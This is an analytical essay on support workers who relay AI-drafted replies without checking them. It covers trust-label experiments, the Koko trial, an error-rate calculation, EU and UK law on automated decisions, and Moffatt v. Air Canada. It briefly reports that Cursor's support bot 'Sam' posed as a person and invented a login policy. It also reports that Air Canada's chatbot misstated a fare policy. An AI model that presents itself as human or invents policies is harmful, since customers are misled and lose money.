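A label can also say that a person and a machine wrote the message together. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested such a label in two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a physician, from AI or from both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and adding a physician to that label made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the joint label described a chatbot's advice that a licensed doctor had revised, and people were also less willing to follow this advice than advice labelled as a physician's alone.

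Human review seemed to matter much more in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 1,010 people about documents for clinical trials. Of the respondents, 43.4% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in documents written by AI alone, compared with 74.7% for AI-written documents reviewed by a human and 85.6% for documents written only by humans. But respondents rated all three arrangements, which would have drawn their attention to the difference, whereas participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues each saw only one label.

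The wording may matter too. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from a few cases. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw the same one of four labels on every comment, or no label at all. The scores below are out of five.

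| Label | Logic of the faulty comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, so the human labels raised scores only for the bad ones. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas refined by a person.

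An honest label for a relayed draft would be closer to "AI with human assistance", and even that would overstate the worker's part if they only clicked to send it. Yet when Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five disclosures, the one most often ranked first said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Customers may therefore prefer the wording that would mislead them most about a relayed reply.

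In Nahar and colleagues' study, unlabelled comments did no better than those labelled AI, but in the Duke survey, unlabelled replies did as well as human ones. The setting probably explains the difference. A stranger's comment on a website could come from a person or a bot, but patients expect a message from their clinic to come from staff. A support reply signed "Henry" is more like the clinic's message.

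The experiment also matters for support because the customer is often the last person who could catch a mistake. Someone who reads Henry's reply less critically than a chatbot's is less likely to spot a contradiction with the guarantee. But the participants were judging arguments in news comments, whereas a support customer has money at stake and knows her own case.

The effect of labels on what people do is less clear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that was too ready to agree with its users. Among 2,610 people, a basic statement that the system was AI made no detectable difference. Stronger warnings lowered people's opinions of the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

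### Apologies and complaints

In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied 180 users of food-delivery apps in China and Britain. Participants read complaints with a reply from either a restaurant or a language model, guessed who had written the reply and rated it. They then learned who had written it and rated it again.

Before participants knew who had written the replies, 70% were satisfied with the compensation offered in the machine's replies and 58% with that in the human ones. This comparison favoured the machine, because the researchers had told the model to apologise and offer redress, while some of the restaurants had denied the problem or blamed the delivery. The second ratings, made after participants learned who wrote each reply, are a better test of the author's effect because the text stayed the same. Satisfaction with the human replies rose. Ratings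 of those replies changed significantly on four of eight measures, including the apology, while ratings of the machine's replies changed significantly on only one.

Hao and colleagues emphasise that a machine's empathy can backfire with emotional complaints. But their published before-and-after tests don't separate emotional complaints from routine ones, so the tests better support the finding that people value an apology more when they know a person wrote it.

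An apology is meant to show something about the person who makes it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. WSU's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* describes research in which disclosing AI reduced trust where customers wanted emotional engagement but had little effect where they wanted efficiency. A customer who has had the same fault three times may care much more about who wrote the reply than one who asks for a tracking number.

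Companies can be open about using software without putting customers off. *The Future of Work* reports five experiments with 1,403 participants in which letting customers see an employee and a chatbot working together could raise satisfaction. Customers saw the two as a more cohesive team and found the service smoother. Le, Sajtos and Kunz, in an article on their research, recommend showing customers how the two coordinate. But customers could be just as satisfied with a team in which the employee checks nothing.

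### The Koko trial

An early dispute about machine-drafted messages concerned Koko, a non-profit service where people in distress exchange short, anonymous messages with volunteers. In October 2022, Koko let volunteers generate a reply with GPT-3 and then edit, send or reject it, much as a support worker can with a drafting assistant. The trial covered about 30,000 messages and 4,000 people.

Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023. According to a news report reproduced on downes.ca, he wrote that people had rated the machine-drafted messages higher than messages volunteers wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But he also wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Koko soon ended the trial. The service's introduction had promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

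Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris then told Gizmodo that the "people" who had learned about the machine were himself and his team. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that Koko had explained the software when users joined, and that each message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

If Morris's later account is right, the Koko case doesn't show that recipients changed their minds after learning about the AI. The higher ratings are also weak evidence, since volunteers could choose when to use a draft and the published accounts don't mention random assignment. The accounts also don't cover what recipients thought the volunteer had done with the draft.

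### What customers believe about checking

The same question remains open in customer service. The labelling experiments measure trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow advice. No published study seems to have shown customers an ordinary reply signed by a support worker and asked whether they think the worker read the policy, or would have noticed if the answer was wrong. The assumptions about Henry are plausible, but nobody has measured how common they are.

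The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.00 out of seven when AI had suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it had only highlighted features in the images. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly.

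The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only if the doctor saw it alongside the images. If the doctor had first examined the images alone, participants trusted the decision about as much as when the AI had only highlighted features. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor.

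These people evidently cared whether the doctor had formed an independent judgment. But the researchers had told them how the doctor worked, which a support customer rarely knows. The experiment can't show whether a customer who hears nothing about the software assumes Henry worked out the answer himself, or thinks about it at all.

### The failed second opinion

An independent answer matters most to a customer who already doubts the chatbot. Suppose the dishwasher maker's chatbot says the guarantee lasts one year. The customer thinks she has read "two years" somewhere, so she asks for a person. Henry puts her question to his drafting assistant, which finds the old article the chatbot used, and he sends her the result. She now believes that two sources agree, although both answers came from the same article.

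The chance that the chatbot and the worker are both wrong is

e[s + (1 − s)h],

where e is the share of questions the chatbot gets wrong, s is the share of those wrong answers that the worker relays, and h is the chance that a worker who finds the answer independently is also wrong on a question the chatbot got wrong. When the worker relays, the error is certain to survive. When he doesn't, it is replaced by his own chance of error.

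If the chatbot and an independent worker each get 5% of questions wrong and the worker never relays, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. If he relays 80% of the time, the figure is

0.05 × [0.8 + (0.2 × 0.05)] = 4.05%,

or about 16 times as high.

This calculation assumes that the worker's software repeats the chatbot's answer and that he relays wrong answers as often as right ones. It also assumes that questions the chatbot gets wrong are no harder than usual for the worker. In practice, some questions are hard for both, and a worker who looks up the guarantee may find the same outdated article. But when workers relay most answers, their skill at finding answers themselves hardly affects the result. With 80% relaying, raising h from 5% to 20% would raise the result only from 4.05% to 4.2%.

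The 80% figure is an illustration. Taobao's workers used a suggestion in only about one chat in five. If a worker relayed 20% of the chatbot's answers, the worker and the chatbot would both be wrong on 1.2% of questions, still nearly five times the rate if the worker always answered independently.

Customers who ask for a person are also more likely than others to have received a wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 30% of the cases that customers dispute. If an independent worker then gives the same answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 2%, even assuming that the two always make the same mistake when both are wrong. If workers instead relay the chatbot's answer in 80% of cases, the chance falls only to about 26%, so the confirmation the customer queued for should barely change her mind.

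Hearing Henry repeat the chatbot's answer will probably change the customer's mind, if she reacts as patients do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a patient with stomach pain suspected a virus, but the AI and the physician both attributed it to the patient's recent diet. Their agreement made the patient more willing to accept the diagnosis. A woman with breast cancer interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* came to trust AI more because it "was usually saying what my physician said". Both reactions make sense if the physician reached a view independently. The customer may likewise trust the chatbot more next time, but she has much less reason to, because Henry only repeated its answer.

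Customers value being able to reach a person. Customer Experience Dive's *A clear path to a live agent grows trust in AI* (2026) reports on a survey by Five9, which sells contact-centre software. In the survey, 55% trusted AI customer service when there was a clear path to a person, compared with about a quarter when there was none. If that person relays the chatbot's answer, some of the extra trust is misplaced.

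### When the named person doesn't exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that they wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", a software program, saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, acknowledged the wrong answer on Reddit and said the company was looking into a bug.

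Sam didn't exist, and everything else a customer might assume about Henry was also false of Sam. The label "automated reply" would have corrected all of these assumptions, though the policy would still have been invented. That label would be inaccurate on a reply that Henry relayed, because a person did send it. The label "sent by a member of our team" would be accurate, but the customer would be just as mistaken about whether anyone had checked the reply. Whether the firm has a duty to disclose the software is a legal question, and the case for labelling it also depends on what checking the firm can provide.

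Cases like Cursor's come to light because customers can discover that there was no person. Relaying is much harder to see, and general complaint figures don't show it. In June 2026 the Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that collects complaints and reviews about companies, published a study of AI and automation, announced in *90% of BBB customer reviews that mention AI services express negative experience* (Brown, 2026). According to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*, complaints mentioning AI or automation rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 25,372 in 2024 and 33,809 in 2025. Of nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023, more than 90% were negative.

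Many of these customers were frustrated that they couldn't solve their problem or reach a person, so the figures are evidence of dissatisfaction with automated service. They don't show what share of all customers were unhappy, because people with a grievance are more likely to write to the bureau. Part of the rise may also reflect wider use of AI. The figures can't measure relaying either. A customer who paid £120 because of Henry's reply would complain about Henry or the dishwasher maker and have no reason to mention AI.

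## What the law counts as human review, and who answers for a wrong reply

In the EU and the UK, the main rules on human review are part of data-protection law and apply only to decisions with serious effects on a person. A bank that refuses to refund a customer's disputed payment has made a decision about her, but a support worker who gives her the wrong phone number has only made a mistake. Most support replies fall outside the rules, including replies that nobody checked. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer usually has to rely on older law about misstatements and contracts.

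### Answers and decisions

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), the special rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. Using a language model to summarise a meeting usually falls outside the rules because the summary has no such effect. Most summaries of support chats probably fall outside them too.

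*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. The table applies these definitions to support replies, and only the frozen account example comes from the ICO.

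| Reply to the customer | Decision about her? | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The returns period is 30 days | No | No |
| The chair maker's phone number is this one | No | No |
| Your dishwasher is out of guarantee, so you must pay £120 | Arguable | Usually not |
| We won't refund the £2,000 payment you disputed | Yes, if software assessed her claim | Probably |
| We have rejected your insurance claim | Yes, if software assessed her claim | Probably |
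| We have frozen your account because of suspected fraud | Yes | It can be |

The dishwasher reply is arguable because the software may only have compared the purchase date with a fixed guarantee period. If it also weighed the customer's history to judge whether she deserved an exception, it evaluated her. A £120 bill won't seriously affect most people, but it might seriously affect someone with no savings. The ICO advises firms that can't reliably tell such customers apart to apply the safeguards to everyone.

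### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

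A company might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". European data-protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which the European Data Protection Board has endorsed. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats the test. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

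In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some machine outputs produced before the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government read the judgment as applying even when a human takes the final decision.

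An outside supplier that scores refund claims for a shop is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the shop's workers refuse nearly every claim with a low score, the score itself may count as the decision. The judgment applies less clearly when one firm runs both the software and the support desk. The court was worried that the agency could deny making the decision while the lender couldn't explain the score. A single firm is responsible for both steps, so the simpler question is whether its worker had any real influence.

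Software may still choose which cases a person should examine. The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that government bodies can use automated risk selection without a specific law if a person then assesses each selected case with meaningful human intervention. They must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand. By the same reasoning, a shop could let software flag suspicious refund claims for a worker to investigate. But if the worker refuses every flagged claim, the software is in effect making the decision.

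### The Uber cases

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824.99 million. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, reports that the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's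 *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

Because the regulator found no reviewer, the fine doesn't settle how much a reviewer has to do. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Taken literally, her statement would require only a glance, but the regulator asks for much more in its guidance.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published that guidance in July 2025. It consists of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to the Dutch government's notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The regulator warned in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a reviewer's decision. In an earlier draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator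 seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, it told firms not to "shift the responsibility for overseeing the entire process onto the assessor". That would rule out the defence that the firm gave the worker an edit button and he didn't use it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let a firm fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU passed in July 2026. On 1 July the proposal still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), and in October *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as the rule that restricts automated decisions in the EU.

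### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has already rewritten its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance expects the person involved to

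- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have discretion and authority to alter it,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO also wants firms to record how the human was involved.

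The new rules are more permissive about automation itself. The ICO describes the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A UK firm can now often automate a significant decision on the basis of its legitimate interests, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. In return, it must tell customers about automated decisions and let them contest the result and obtain a human review, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

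For a UK firm, then, the danger of a nominal check is often that the firm does not realise it needs safeguards. If it believes its workers make the decisions, it may offer none, not even the review it would know it had to offer if it openly automated refusals. It would then break the law, even though it could have automated the same refusals lawfully with safeguards.

The guidance is not settled. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator said a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take a separate statutory code into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect until 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that in November the code was still forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations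 implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### A relayed refusal

Suppose a bank customer says a fraudster took £2,000 from her account. Software assesses her payment history and how she approved the transfer, classifies her conduct as careless, and drafts a refusal. A worker with two other chats open reads the draft, sees nothing odd, and sends it under his name.

The customer's finances are at stake, so the refusal is probably a significant decision. The worker saw it before it reached her, which satisfies the timing requirement. But he looked at neither the payment record nor her account of what happened, so he didn't consider the relevant data. If he can't approve a £2,000 refund or send the case to someone who can, he also lacks authority. Under both the European guidelines and the ICO's draft, the bank should treat the refusal as solely automated. The bank would then need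 one of the three exceptions in the EU and would have to provide the safeguards in the UK.

A colleague who opens the records, considers the customer's explanation and agrees with the software might send the same words, but his refusal would involve a human decision. Firms must demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR, so the bank has to be able to show whether such a review took place, and a log that records only a click on "send" can't show that.

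If the customer contests the refusal, a second test applies. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while a firm is making a decision, from human intervention, which a customer can request after a solely automated decision. Intervention must include a review that could change the decision. Under the European guidelines, the reviewer should also consider any new information from the customer. A worker who puts the customer's complaint into the same assistant and sends back its answer has neither reviewed the decision nor considered the new information.

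Many support desks would find these legal tests uncomfortably strict, but the tests don't measure whether the reviewer catches errors. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts would meet most of the ICO's criteria. The ICO's list also doesn't mention time, although someone with only a few seconds can hardly take the relevant data into account. A firm can probably comply with the wording and still have a weak check.

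### The right to a person in financial services

Customers who buy financial services online in the EU have a right to deal with a person even when the company has made no decision about them. Directive 2023/2673, whose rules have applied since 19 June 2026, covers banking, credit, insurance, investment, payment and personal pension contracts that consumers make at a distance. If the trader uses online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The trader must provide it in the same language as the pre-contract information. If other EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead.

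The right is part of a duty to explain the contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her. The directive has no test of authority or competence like the one in the data-protection guidelines, and it doesn't stop the worker from using a drafting assistant. But if a chatbot's explanation of an insurance exclusion confused the customer, a worker who pastes in the same explanation hasn't explained it adequately. The purpose of the rule therefore counts against relaying a chatbot's answers, though its wording doesn't address the practice.

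Borrowers have a stronger right under the new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, which has applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can afford a loan, the applicant can ask the lender to have a person explain the assessment, hear her view and review the decision. Both directives work through national laws, so the details vary by country. Neither binds the UK.

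### What the EU AI Act adds

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the EU's AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Four of the Act's articles seem relevant to a support desk, but the two that deal most directly with human review rarely apply to one.

| Article | What firms must do | Status | Ordinary support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, staff literacy | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies now, in amended form | Covered |
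| 14, human oversight | Build high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely covered |
| 26, duties of users | Give oversight of high-risk systems to people with competence, training, authority and support | Delayed to the same dates | Rarely covered |
| 50, disclosure | Design systems that talk to people so that those people know it is AI | This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 | Chatbots covered, relayed drafts probably not |

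The amended Article 4 still requires firms to take measures to develop employees' AI literacy, but they don't have to ensure that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means". A course on how language models work would probably help a firm comply, but it wouldn't teach a worker which appliances the guarantee covers.

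Articles 14 and 26 come much closer to describing a real check. Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. But both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved many of the deadlines for those systems to 2027 and 2028. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, but not answering customers' questions about products. The Act is therefore more likely to require oversight of the software that scores Henry than of the software that writes his replies.

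Article 14 can still matter indirectly. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses the article to help explain what human intervention means under the GDPR.

The disclosure duty for chatbots went ahead on schedule. The amendments gave some existing systems more time to mark synthetic content, but AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* states that the delay doesn't extend to systems that interact directly with people. On a plain reading, a drafting assistant interacts with Henry, and Henry interacts with the customer, so nobody has to tell the customer about the assistant. A regulator might argue that a worker who sends every draft unread is only passing along the assistant's messages. That argument would stretch the word "directly", and the firm could answer that a person received the customer's messages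 and sent the reply.

### When human review removes the label

Some laws require a label on machine-written messages unless a person has reviewed them. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

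The EU AI Act has a similar exception. Firms that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule seldom applies to private replies to customers.

These waivers make sense because a doctor who has corrected a draft and stands behind it has made it her own, and labeling it AI-generated could lead patients to discount sound advice. In the Duke survey, an AI label lowered patients' satisfaction even when the text was the same.

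But that gives clinics a reason to want the label gone, and AB 3030 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Say a clinician's time costs $3 a minute. A ten-second glance costs 50 cents and a two-minute check against the patient's record costs $6. Since either one removes the label, the clinic saves money by choosing the glance, unless it has some other reason to pay for the longer check, such as fear of a malpractice claim. If the physicians in the planted-error study had been writing to real patients in California, their replies could have gone out with the errors and without a label.

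A patient who receives an incorrect message without a label also loses a warning when it would help most. A label would at least include a reason to be careful and someone to call. Data-protection law creates a similar incentive, since meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated ones, but under its guidelines a token gesture doesn't count. AB 3030 relies instead on the ordinary meaning of "read and reviewed" and on clinicians' professional duties.

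### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Most wrong support replies raise the simpler question of whether the customer can get her money back. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The account below follows its decision.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline wouldn't consider requests made after travel. Moffatt telephoned an Air Canada employee, who estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned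 whether a customer could apply after travelling.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the page.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

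Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low. Rivers added the two fares, $794.98 and $845.38, and got $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, so he changed a figure of Moffatt's that had been right. He made another $10 error in calculating the reduced fare.

The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly, offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms that it never produced. A firm with clear terms and better evidence might do better elsewhere.

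### When a worker passes on the mistake

If the telephone employee had read the chatbot's answer aloud, Air Canada would probably have been in a worse position. Employers have long been liable for careless statements their employees make in the course of their work. The customer would have had no link to the correct page, and even less reason to doubt a person the airline employed to answer such questions.

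A firm is usually still liable for a wrong reply when the employee used a forbidden tool. In common-law countries such as Canada, Australia and England, an employer is generally liable when an employee does authorised work in an unauthorised way. Looking up a phone number for a customer is ordinary support work, even if the bank never approved ChatGPT for it. The firm can discipline the worker and may have a claim against its software supplier, but neither changes its liability to the customer.

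A worker can also bind the firm to a promise. Suppose Henry tells the dishwasher customer that the firm will waive the £120 charge. His limit is £50, but she doesn't know that. By putting him in charge of such conversations, the firm may have led her to believe that he could agree to a waiver, which lawyers call apparent authority. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a broader rule for services, under which anything the trader's staff say or write about the service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy or when making a later decision about the service.

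The remedy depends on the error. If Henry wrongly tells the customer to pay, she can claim the £120 back under the guarantee, provided she finds out that it lasts two years. The shop customer who was wrongly told she could return an opened item is in a harder position because she had already bought it. She can claim the wasted postage as a loss caused by the false statement, but local contract law determines whether she can make the shop accept the return. A customer who never relied on the answer, or who knew it was wrong, usually has no claim over it.

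Human review could help a firm defend a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, but a nominal check may weaken that defense. If the firm's logs show that a worker approved a long answer about an insurance exclusion in six seconds without opening the policy, the customer can use them as evidence that the firm did not take reasonable care.

These claims give firms only a limited incentive to check replies. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, and had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Few people would do that for £120, and someone who got the answer by telephone may have no record of it. Many relayed errors will therefore cost the firm nothing, even where the law favours the customer.

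### Firms that advertise human review

A firm that tells customers "a specialist checks every answer" may also break consumer law if the claim is false. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader may not deceive consumers about a product's main characteristics, including after-sale assistance and complaint handling, if the deception is likely to affect what they buy or do. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar ban and allows the competition authority itself to fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that matter to consumers.

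Whether such a claim is false depends on what an ordinary customer takes "checks" to mean. If workers only relay the drafts, a customer who chose the firm for its human review, or who paid a bill because a specialist had supposedly confirmed it, has a good argument that the firm misled her. "Our team sends every reply" would be legally safer but much less attractive to customers. A first name at the end of a message makes no explicit promise, so a case based on Henry's signature alone would be harder to win.

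The enforcement cases so far mostly concern exaggerated claims about software. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A firm that advertises human review without knowing whether its reviewers stop any wrong replies similarly can't support its claim.

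### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and others demand meaningful human input. Green objects that all three kinds assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the research shows that people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and often fail to correct it.

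Green also argues that the rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that might have had to prove its software reliable can point to the human reviewer instead, and when something goes wrong, blame shifts from those who chose the software to that reviewer. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

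Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price partly answer Green in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They share much of the scepticism about error correction, but point out that people in the loop have other purposes. A person can listen to someone's side of the story, explain a decision, slow a process that would otherwise run too fast, or take over when the system breaks. A law that requires "a human" without specifying which of these purposes it is for is likely to achieve none of them reliably. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify the purpose and regulate the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's training, workload and tools.

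Green's evidence is about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape. A shop's customer can go elsewhere and can sue over a misstatement, so a firm can't shed responsibility as easily as he fears an agency might. But a customer who never learns that the answer was wrong will do neither. His first point applies almost as well to customer support, because the physicians missed so many errors and Taobao's workers have so little time.

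The critique is strongest against a rule like AB 3030's, which grants an exemption for human review without requiring evidence that the review works. It is weaker against the customer's right to contest a refusal. Unlike a worker approving the hundredth draft of the day, a reviewer who hears a bank customer say "I never approved that payment" has a specific reason to doubt the software and a place to start looking.

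## What a support worker needs to be a real check

Most drafts reach the support worker without a customer's objection to point him to an error, so the firm has to make it possible for him to find errors and change the answer. He needs authority, training, time and evidence independent of the draft. Each of these addresses a failure that researchers or workers have described, but nobody seems to have tested all four together.

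### Authority to change the answer

The worker who remembered the dishwasher's two-year guarantee still sent the draft with the old one-year rule because he lacked five permissions. A firm can grant all five in its handbook, but its targets and software can still stop workers from using them.

| Permission | In the dishwasher case | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the draft | He discards it and writes his own reply | Rejecting takes more clicks than sending |
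| Depart from the script | He writes that the guarantee lasts two years | Monitoring software marks him down |
| Delay the reply | He promises an answer by tomorrow | The chat counts against him as unsolved |
| Grant a remedy within limits | He waives the charge | His limit is below most repair bills |
| Reach the policy owner | He asks the product team which article is right | The only route is a form that takes a week |

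The firm can keep its refund limits. A worker who may waive up to £50 doesn't need a £120 limit if someone with that limit can approve a £120 waiver the same day.

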